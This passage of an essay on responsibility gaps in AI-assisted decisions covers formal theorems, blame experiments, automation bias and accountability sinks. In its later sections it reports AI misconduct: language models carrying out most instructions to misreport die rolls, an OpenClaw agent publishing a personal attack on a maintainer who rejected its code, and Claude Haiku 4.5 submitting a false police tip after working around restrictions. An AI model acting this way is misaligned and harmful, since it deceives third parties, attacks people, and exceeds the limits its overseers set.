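Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a point in the procedure if, from there, the agent can guarantee a Yes and can also guarantee a No. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every path from start to finish passes through a point where some agent is a dictator. The dictator can differ between paths. For example, the panel could first vote on which member should decide the appeal alone.

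Their main theorem concerns procedures with perfect information, in which everyone always knows what has happened so far. Such a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

One half of the proof is that if the path passed a dictator, that agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome and is therefore responsible for the actual one.

For the other half, suppose that a procedure has no gap but one of its paths never passes a dictator. Somebody is responsible for the outcome of that path, so at some point along it somebody could guarantee an outcome. Take the first such point, and suppose Ann could guarantee a Yes there. She could not also guarantee a No, or she would be a dictator. The procedure can therefore continue so that Ann keeps her guarantee of a Yes, never gains the power to guarantee a No, and gets her Yes. Nobody else can guarantee a No along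 the way, because that person's strategy and Ann's would then both have to succeed, which is impossible. Nobody could guarantee a No earlier either, because this is the first point where anybody could guarantee anything. So nobody is responsible for this Yes, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure has no gap.

Once the manager has voted to grant the loan in the panel's open vote, the analyst is in Ann's position. The analyst can guarantee that the loan is granted but not that it is refused. If she votes to grant it, nobody is responsible for the result.

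An unwelcome consequence of the theorem is that managers can be responsible for decisions they delegate. Suppose the head of lending can grant the baker's appeal, refuse it or refer it to the panel, and he refers it. If the panel refuses it by a simultaneous vote, none of its members is responsible, but he is, because he could have granted it himself. Naumov and Tao's example is a university dean who passes unpopular decisions to a committee.

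The result depends on there being exactly two outcomes, and Naumov and Tao give an example in which it fails once "Maybe" is possible. Suppose the manager must rule out one of three options (grant, refuse or defer), and the AI system then chooses between the other two. The manager could have ruled out whichever outcome occurs, so there is no gap. But neither is ever a dictator, because neither can guarantee each of the three outcomes.

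The answer also depends on the definition of responsibility. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes three agents who all vote, by paper ballot, to kill a cat. None of them could have guaranteed the cat's survival, so none is responsible by the definition above, though most people would say that all three are. Another definition, best-effort responsibility, matches that judgement. It makes a voter responsible for a harm if she did not take the action that gave the best chance of avoiding it, which here was a vote to spare the cat. The theorem shows that if an organisation wants someone to have had the power to settle the outcome herself, its procedure must give someone that power. It does not show that nobody is to blame after an ordinary vote.

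### What the decider knows

Few organisations have perfect information. Naumov and Tao discuss drawing straws, where Alice hides which of two straws is short and Bob picks one. If Bob loses, the original definition makes him responsible, because picking the other straw would have given him the result he wanted. This is absurd because he could not tell the straws apart. So when information is imperfect, Naumov and Tao hold an agent responsible only if the agent knew how to guarantee the other outcome.

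An epistemic dictator knows how to guarantee a Yes and how to guarantee a No. A semi-epistemic dictator knows how to guarantee one of them and has some way of guaranteeing the other, perhaps without knowing what it is. A procedure has no gap if every path passes an epistemic dictator, and every path in a procedure without a gap passes at least a semi-epistemic one. But some procedures without a gap have a path that passes no epistemic dictator, and some procedures have a gap even though every path passes at least a semi-epistemic dictator.

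The definition of the outcomes matters in the case of the credit officer who refused the baker's loan. If the outcomes are "grant" and "refuse", and she may override any score, she is a dictator and knows it. But the baker complains that the refusal was a mistake. If the outcomes are "correct decision" and "mistake", the officer is like Bob, because one of her two options is correct but she cannot tell which from the summary.

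If she could have opened the full file, she did know a strategy, which was to read it and then decide, so the formal definition makes her responsible again. But the definition ignores time, and she could hardly do this for all sixty of her files in a day.

### More than one responsible agent

An outcome can also have too many responsible agents. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines "diffusion" as more than one agent being responsible for the same outcome. If the American President vetoes a bill and Congress then fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, and each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao proved that when agents act one at a time and see all earlier moves, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion. With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start. A majority vote by paper ballot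 avoids diffusion without a dictator, but with three or more voters it does so by making nobody responsible.

Organisations often try to ensure that someone is responsible by making people act in a fixed order. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, show that this works only in some cases. In many American states, a death row prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The board decides first. If it refuses and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible for the execution. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused, and the governor never got to decide.

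One proposal is to look a step further back and assign second-order responsibility to an agent if nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense but that agent could have made sure that somebody would be. The clemency board has second-order responsibility because saying yes would have left the governor with the power to decide. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) proves that going back d steps always finds somebody if the procedure has at most d agents. But avoiding second-order responsibility can require an odd choice. If the manager on the bank's panel has voted to refuse, the analyst can avoid second-order responsibility for a refusal only by voting to grant, which leaves the decision to the AI system.

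Jiang and Naumov also asked how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps and diffusion. They considered procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and counted only outcomes that break a stated rule, such as "no eligible applicant loses a loan". A table can list every combination of actions for a panel of three, but thirty agents with two options each have more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov therefore describe the procedure with a logical formula, which can be much shorter.

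Showing that there is no gap means showing that for every combination that breaks the rule, there is an agent with an action that would have kept the rule for all later actions by the others. This condition has three alternating layers, "for every", "there is" and "for all". Jiang and Naumov proved that checking it is Π₃-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem with those three layers. Checking for diffusion has one layer fewer and is Π₂-complete.

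Checking for both properties together is Π₂-complete, which is easier than the harder of the two separate checks. If exactly one agent may be responsible, the first agent who can guarantee that the rule is kept must also settle whether it is kept, because anyone who could still affect the outcome afterwards could become responsible too. This requirement removes a layer from the combined check.

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do any of these checks efficiently for every procedure. This limit applies to the worst cases, and many real procedures are small or simple. When someone has written out the whole tree of possible moves, a computer can check it for gaps in time that grows only moderately with its size, but the tree itself may be enormous.

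### Diffusion on purpose

Mohsen and Naumov think it can be good to have several responsible agents. They say a procedure has k-oversight if, for each harmful outcome, at least k agents are responsible. Their example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of waste into one of two nearby lakes. Each lake is within reach of four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. If one AI agent directs all six factories, one agent is responsible whenever fish die. If one agent directs the first three and another directs the last three, both are responsible. Either agent could have saved all the fish by sending one load to each lake, because the other can send at most two loads to any lake.

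They proved that if some division of control gives k-oversight, then some division among just k agents does too. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. The algorithm can be efficient because it starts from a full map of the procedure instead of a short formula.

Oversight of this kind requires somebody to be responsible only for the harmful outcomes, so it does not need a dictator. Suppose a bank let either of two officers grant a loan. Both would be responsible for every refusal, since either could have prevented it, but nobody would be responsible for a grant. If one of the two were an AI system, a human would still be responsible for every refusal. This would suit the baker, but the bank also cares about loans that people fail to repay, and nobody would be responsible for granting those. If both officers had to agree to grant a loan,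 as with the missile officers' keys, both would be responsible for every grant and nobody for a refusal. The bank therefore has to decide which mistakes it most wants somebody to be responsible for.

Mohsen and Naumov suggest that two-oversight protects against a single rogue agent. This is true of what the agents have the power to do, but the second agent may not notice that anything is wrong. Two officers who read the same faulty summary would each have had the power to grant the baker's loan, but neither would have had a reason to.

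### Measuring a voter's share

Under all these definitions, an agent is either responsible or not. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2018), Chockler and Halpern instead use a scale from 0 to 1, which they first proposed in 2004. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change before she becomes decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other people must change their votes to make it 6–5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and has a degree of 1. The five losing voters have a degree of 0 because they did not cause the result.

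These numbers add up to nearly 2 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states that the degree of responsibility does not act like a probability at all.

The approaches disagree sharply about the bank's panel when its members vote at the same time and wrongly refuse a loan.

| Approach | All three vote to refuse | Two vote to refuse, one to grant |
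|---|---|---|
| Could have guaranteed the other outcome | Nobody | Nobody |
| Did not make the best effort | All three | The two who voted to refuse |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/2 each | 1 for each of the two, 0 for the third |

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame. This is the average degree of responsibility an agent would have across the situations she thought possible before she acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

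Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may consider what someone should have known instead of what she did know. If the credit officer was certain that summaries never leave anything out, her degree of blame for a mistaken refusal is 0. If she should have known that one refusal in fifty is mistaken, her degree of blame by the court's standard is 1/50. Degree of blame is a sensible measure of risk but a poor measure of guilt, because it could be very wrong to sign refusals for years, knowing that one in fifty is mistaken, and never check any.

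They say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements depend on, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. It is more clearly useful to an engineer, because if a component with a degree of 1 fails, nothing else will make up for it.

### Measuring a human's share beside a machine

Chockler and Halpern's measure looks back at a single decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted one that designers could apply to a system's decisions in general, before anything went wrong. They ask how much of the uncertainty about the final action remains once one knows everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. If Z is the final action and A stands for all the automation's variables, then

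human share = H(Z | A) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has 0. In general, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of action z. H(Z | A) is the average entropy that remains when one knows A. The human share is 0 if the automation's variables fully predict the action, and 1 if they don't help to predict it at all.

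Suppose an AI system recommends granting half of all loans, and an officer follows each kind of recommendation 95% of the time. To someone who doesn't know the recommendation, her decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty to −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so her share is 29%. If she follows each kind of recommendation 99% of the time, her share is 8%.

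Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets under human supervision. When the machine's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell the two apart, was more than double the human's, the human's share of responsibility fell below 20%, even though the human could always overrule the machine. At three times the human's sensitivity, the share was close to zero. The share was the same whether the human had to approve each attack or could only stop it.

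Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable the machine is and relies on it exactly as much as she should. Her share of responsibility is low because her own observations add little, not because she is lazy. It rose to between 40% and 50% when she and the machine's designers had very different views of how bad each kind of mistake would be, even if the machine was three times as sensitive as she was.

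A low share is therefore hard to interpret. An officer who reads every file carefully and finds that the system is nearly always right gets the same 8% as one who signs without reading. An officer who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets 100%. The measure also assumes that the human and the machine behave consistently over time, so a bank whose officers slowly stop overriding low scores would have to keep recalculating it.

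### Does the final decider have control?

These formulas describe power and influence, which matter to responsibility but do not amount to it. None of them includes duty. A technician who could switch off the server that sends out refusals could have prevented every one of them, but the baker has no reason to complain to him. The formulas also don't take into account whether an agent is a fitting target of blame. An AI system that joins in a unanimous vote of three gets the same score of 1/2 as its human colleagues.

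In practice, organisations already do what the theorem implies they should, by naming one person to make the final decision. This closes the formal gap if that person can decide either way. Whether the credit officer has that power depends on how one draws the tree. An override needs written grounds, so if the summary contains none, she formally has a second option but can hardly use it. When she cannot grant a loan, she is not a dictator in the theorem's sense, and we have to look for someone who could have prevented the refusal among those who set the policy or chose the software.

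She also has to know enough to use her power well. Douer and Meyer warn that requiring a human in the loop can put someone there to satisfy a regulation, where they have little effect on the results and a good chance of being blamed for them.

The bank cannot tell from its officer's signatures whether she is in that position, because careful and automatic agreement look the same in the records. It could find out by slipping test files into her work, some with a summary that omits a decisive letter, and counting how many of these omissions she catches. If she catches almost none at sixty files a day but most at twenty, she lacked time at the higher workload, since her formal power was the same in both cases.

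## Who is blamed in practice, and can the human in charge really answer?

The bank could use test files with planted omissions to measure how much control its officer has over the refusals she signs. People who hear about a mistake afterwards rarely know how much control the person in charge had. They know roughly what happened, who took part and perhaps that an AI system was involved, but they still blame someone. Psychologists have begun to measure whom they blame.

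### Sharing a mistake with an AI system

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 online participants. Each participant read about a team that processed loan applications, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The text gave no hint about which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (none on the person in question) to 100 (all on that person).

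| Experiment | Person in question | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | An employee | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
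| 4 | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In every comparison, the person's share of the responsibility was larger when the other member was an AI. People paired with an AI in the first experiment still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on it, but those paired with a human colleague put even more on the colleague. Answers varied more among people paired with an AI, which suggests that people disagree about how much blame an AI system can take.

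Nyilasy and colleagues think the human's share rises because people see the human as more autonomous than the AI. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as much freer to act independently. Statistically, this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the human's share. The researchers measured these beliefs but did not vary them, so the result does not prove that they cause the shift. The researchers found no support for two other explanations, that the AI threatened people's sense of their own worth or that people thought it had less of a mind.

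Nobody in these experiments stood to lose a job, and the researchers did not preregister their plans. The slider also let participants divide responsibility only between the two members of the team, so anyone who blamed whoever bought the AI system, or the company that built it, could not record this. People might divide responsibility quite differently if they could also blame the bank.

### A general and two pilots

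In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's example of the autonomous weapon into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general each were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

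Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, with an effect size of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, with effect sizes between 0.58 and 0.73. The average for pilot and general together hardly changed, so people seem to have moved some of the responsibility up the chain of command. The move was incomplete, because they still rated the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot.

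On average, American and German participants rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to be reluctant to call a robot morally responsible.

In 2016 Danaher predicted a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for what a machine has done but can find nobody who deserves it. Kneer and Christen's participants did look for someone to hold responsible, which supports the first half of this prediction. But the questions were about responsibility, not punishment, and people may treat the two differently. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which people in charge escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated a task to a machine rather than a person.

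### Why the results seem to conflict

Kneer and Christen describe the earlier research as mixed. In some studies people judged AI systems less harshly than humans who did the same thing, and in others they judged them as harshly or more harshly. Some of this conflict disappears when the experiments' comparisons are taken into account. The same participants can give an AI pilot a high blame rating and a human pilot an even higher one, so finding that people blame AI is compatible with finding that they blame it less than humans.

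The way participants answer also matters. Separate scales let them hold everyone fully responsible, whereas on a slider any responsibility they take off the AI goes to the human. The loan experiments and the pilot experiment may therefore both have found that people give an AI less responsibility than a human in the same position, with the slider turning that reduction into more responsibility for the person alongside the AI. However, Kneer and Christen found that the general's rating rose even though their scales did not require it to.

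The stories also differed in that everyone knew the pilot had dropped the bomb, but nobody knew which member of the loan team had made the mistake. Meier, Wylie and Laham point out in *Who's to Blame* that earlier research mostly examined a single agent or a machine under human supervision, and that little was known about cases where a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm.

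How responsible people feel while they work can also differ from how responsible they say they are afterwards. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research suggesting that working with an AI system can weaken people's sense of their own agency. This is compatible with the loan experiments. A credit officer might feel that she is just processing recommendations and take less care than she should. When a recommendation turns out to be wrong, she might then blame herself more than she should, because she feels the software could not have known better.

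### Asking a machine to cheat

The experiments on blame begin after the harm. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, looked at what people ask a machine to do in the first place. In the main task, participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

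- They wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls.
- They chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, which could be honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest.
- They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Of the people who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who delegated were almost the same.

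Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. This is easier to avoid when they turn a dial towards profit, without spelling out how to cheat, than when they write "if the die shows 1, report 6". The interfaces also differed in other ways, such as the number of options they offered, so this may not be the whole explanation. But the sharp fall in honesty did not depend on the dial's wording, since other labels had a similar effect.

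When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die task, they asked human and machine agents to cheat about equally often. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though complying earned them more. Four language models followed about 95% of these instructions in the die task and about 60% in a second task, where cheating meant evading a tax that went to the Red Cross. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. Much as with Mythos 5, a specific prohibition worked better than a general appeal to ethics.

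Those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The results for rules, examples and the dial do not depend on the model, because they concern what people asked for.

A bank could do something similar without anyone intending fraud. If the head of lending told a human assistant to leave out letters that help applicants, the assistant might refuse, and would certainly remember being asked. If he instead told an AI agent to keep summaries short and losses low, and rewarded his team for both, the agent might leave out the same letters. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses the term "agency laundering" for the wrong people can commit when they obscure their moral responsibility by inserting technology into their decisions. It may be hard to prove in this case because he didn't mention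 letters in his instructions.

### The person closest to the machine

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the system's reputation and the people who built it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, made fatal mistakes. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid much less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and left them with a sudden emergency.

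In a more recent example, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that the software had failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber's safety procedures were inadequate. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

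The driver is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her the tedious job of supervising a car that usually drove itself, and people are known to be bad at this. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* lists the driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership and the regulators as candidates for responsibility, and concludes that the old search for a culprit is losing relevance. That is an odd conclusion to draw from this case, since the search did end with a culprit, the driver, who had the least power of those listed.

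The baker's credit officer is closer to Elish's idea. Her name is on the refusal, she did nothing obviously careless, and the bank would name her first if a journalist asked who had refused the loan.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations produced by software after a decision can make matters worse. Suppose the bank's system gives the baker this explanation: "We would have granted your loan if you had not missed a repayment." The system now sounds like someone who has reasons, and so like someone she could blame. The message also implies that she controlled the result, although she never missed a repayment. Lima and colleagues warn that developers could use both the algorithm and the people it judges as scapegoats. They draw on other people's research and do not test whether explanations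 actually increase blame, but the danger of blaming the person judged seems real even without an experiment.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Whether the officer deserves any blame depends partly on what a careful person in her place would notice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students do a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event that was visible on the instruments, students who had the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

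Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right category for about 82% of the images when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. These specialists could see the whole image, whereas the credit officer had a summary that left out the evidence.

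Human review can still be useful. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Working together tended to improve on that better result when the person outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed the person. A human check is therefore most likely to help when the reviewer has information the system lacks, such as what a lender's apology means, and least likely to help when the system already outperforms its reviewers, which is where organisations often add a check for reassurance.

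In 2022, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it seem acceptable to use a faulty algorithm because a human is supposedly there to correct it. Green proposed that an agency should have to show in advance that the algorithm suits the task and that its form of oversight works. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, similarly objects that rules require close examination of algorithms but take the people who supervise them on trust, and proposes holding both to the same standards.

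This matters for laws that require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems, and for whether the person in charge can answer for a decision. *The Decision No One Authored* uses the example of a recruiter who relies on an AI system. The firm can name her as the person responsible, but she has not weighed one candidate against another, so she has no reasoning to explain. If a rejected candidate asks why, she can answer no better than the branch employee who takes the baker's call.

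A human in this position may also become worse at noticing mistakes. SmarterArticles describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, who found that employers expected workers to defend decisions the workers had not made. If those workers had no continuing chance to learn from their listeners, having to justify the AI's output tended to push them into going along with it. This makes sense because an employee who repeatedly has to defend a refusal has good reason to start believing in it.

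### How organisations gain when nobody answers

The misplaced blame described so far comes from ordinary psychology, but an organisation can also benefit when nobody is in a position to answer. The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that breaks the connection between the people a decision affects and anyone who could change it, so that complaints get no response. One example in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) is from Amsterdam's airport in 1999, where staff of the airline KLM put 440 ground squirrels through a shredder because the animals' papers were not in order. The staff were following a procedure written by people who had not considered squirrels.

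The management scholars Mikko Vesa and Janne Tienari described the beliefs that can keep an accountability sink going. According to *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), they argue that organisations present AI as objective and independent of human influence, and that this "rationalized unaccountability" shields the people behind it from consequences. An accountability sink can come about by accident, but rationalised unaccountability is a way of justifying that structure, and somebody benefits from it.

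A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth alleges that the company used a program called nH Predict to deny care that patients' doctors had approved, that it knew the program was wrong 90% of the time, and that it counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision about coverage. The case is still going on, and the allegations are unproven. If they are true, the arrangement was an accountability sink that saved the company money whenever a patient gave up. Even if the company's account is correct, it remains unclear how often the reviewers disagreed with the program.

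It is harder to tell how often organisations escape accountability deliberately. Nguyen and colleagues coded passages from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with people who work on AI. They found 27 passages in the papers about organisations that escape accountability by describing AI as inevitable or too complex to govern, but only four in the interviews. They suggest that practitioners may take such talk for granted and no longer notice it. Another possible explanation is that scholars are inclined to see strategy in what is mostly disorganisation. The difference matters little to the baker, but it affects the remedy, because a disorganised bank might welcome a better complaints procedure, while a bank that profits from its refusals would not.

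### Does any arrangement defeat accountability regardless of effort?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements of people, machines and institutions, nobody can be held to account "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive AI unaccountability. They identified 20 conditions that contribute to it from the papers and interviews, and grouped them into nine categories. Some conditions are structural, such as the spreading of responsibility across suppliers. Others are technological, such as the opacity of a model, or normative, such as a habit of putting profit first. The conditions can also reinforce one another. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand and therefore harder to supervise.

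They turned each condition into a question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-sounding name, a blog and accounts on other sites, and OpenClaw's default template encouraged this with the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". For more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to its blog rather than to his account of events. The agent posted an apology, then immediately resumed submitting changes to other projects.

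Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. They did not detect automation bias, pressure for profit, or claims that the system was too complex to govern.

The number is less alarming than it sounds. Several of the questions ask whether the AI system itself is a legal person, is like a natural person, or can learn from punishment, and the answer is no for practically every AI system in use. The baker's bank would fail those questions too, and probably the ones about opacity and about tracing a result to its cause. Yet an ombudsman can summon the bank, question it and make sure it pays. A high score shows that accountability could fail in many ways, not that it has failed. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case, and they relied on three public sources.

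Nguyen and colleagues explain that "regardless of effort" means no effort can succeed while the arrangement stays as it is, though how deeply the arrangement would have to change varies. If any successful effort counts as a change to the arrangement, the claim is true by definition, just as a locked door stops everyone as long as nobody unlocks it. Nguyen and colleagues also concede that most of their conditions could change, some through ordinary measures such as naming who is responsible, others only through new rules or incentives that powerful companies would resist.

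A small group of conditions remains that nobody can remove, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. But these conditions do not rule out holding someone accountable. As one interviewee, a professor of computer science, said, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." You would sue the owner. The agent in the matplotlib case had an owner, but nobody could find them. A website that required every agent to have a verified owner would have fixed that, even though the agent would still have been incapable of remorse.

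The framework is more useful as a list of questions than as a theory of impossibility. One of the best questions is whether the person who is formally responsible has the authority to intervene. Another is whether the people who run a system know of any standards that apply to it. This last condition appeared in 20 interview passages but in none of the academic papers.

### A false tip and a bombed school

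In the matplotlib case, the actor was unknown. Two other cases from 2026 went wrong even though everyone knew which organisations were involved.

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The report describes unintended actions Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

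Anthropic gave an account and changed its conduct, which is much of what Bovens requires. But the police, as the forum, depended on Anthropic for information. They had no reason to think that an AI company had sent the message, so they could not ask about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic also judged the seriousness of the matter itself. There is no sign of a moral crumple zone, since the public account did not single out an employee. But it is easier for a company to be open about a tip that wasted a few minutes of somebody's time than about something that killed people.

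On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike.

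These statements could all be true at once. Old information can pass through working software to a human who approves the target, just as the false repayment record passed through the bank's summary to an officer who signed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably shared the work, but even if a human makes the final decision, it is reasonable to ask how long any of them had to check whether the file's description of a building was still correct.

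Unlike OpenClaw's unknown operator, the people who could answer for Minab can be identified. The armed forces keep records, and investigators can question everyone in the chain of command. But the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. It could still give the public an account, so the case doesn't show that accountability can fail despite every effort. Until it does, any claim about whether the AI was to blame is a guess.

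### Naming one person

Many experts conclude that organisations should stop describing AI agents as decision-makers. In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 experts agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to shift responsibility away from themselves. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought that treating agents as autonomous may be fine when the stakes are low.

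The result is a prediction by 21 people whom the organisers chose, so it is weak evidence of what actually fails. The accompanying recommendations include naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that uses it, so that responsibility stays shared. SmarterArticles points out that these two recommendations are in tension, because a name is much easier to produce than a system of shared responsibility, and a court or a newspaper will look for a name first.

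They can be compatible if the organisation names the right person. The bank could name its credit officer, who can sign a refusal or decline to sign it but has no control over the summaries. She would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she could not prevent. The bank could instead name the head of lending, who can suspend the agent, pay for checks against the full files and reduce the number of decisions each officer has to make in a day. He could tell the baker what he had done to stop letters going missing, and she could judge whether that was enough.

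## Who answers in law, and could an AI system be made liable?

The bank can choose whom to name as responsible when something goes wrong, but a court doesn't have to accept that choice. Legal duties to explain a decision, or to pay for its consequences, often depend on which step counts as the decision and who carried it out. The credit officer's signature is the most obvious step to treat as the decision, but judges in Europe and the United States have recently considered earlier steps, looking at the software and the companies that supply it.

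### When a credit score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

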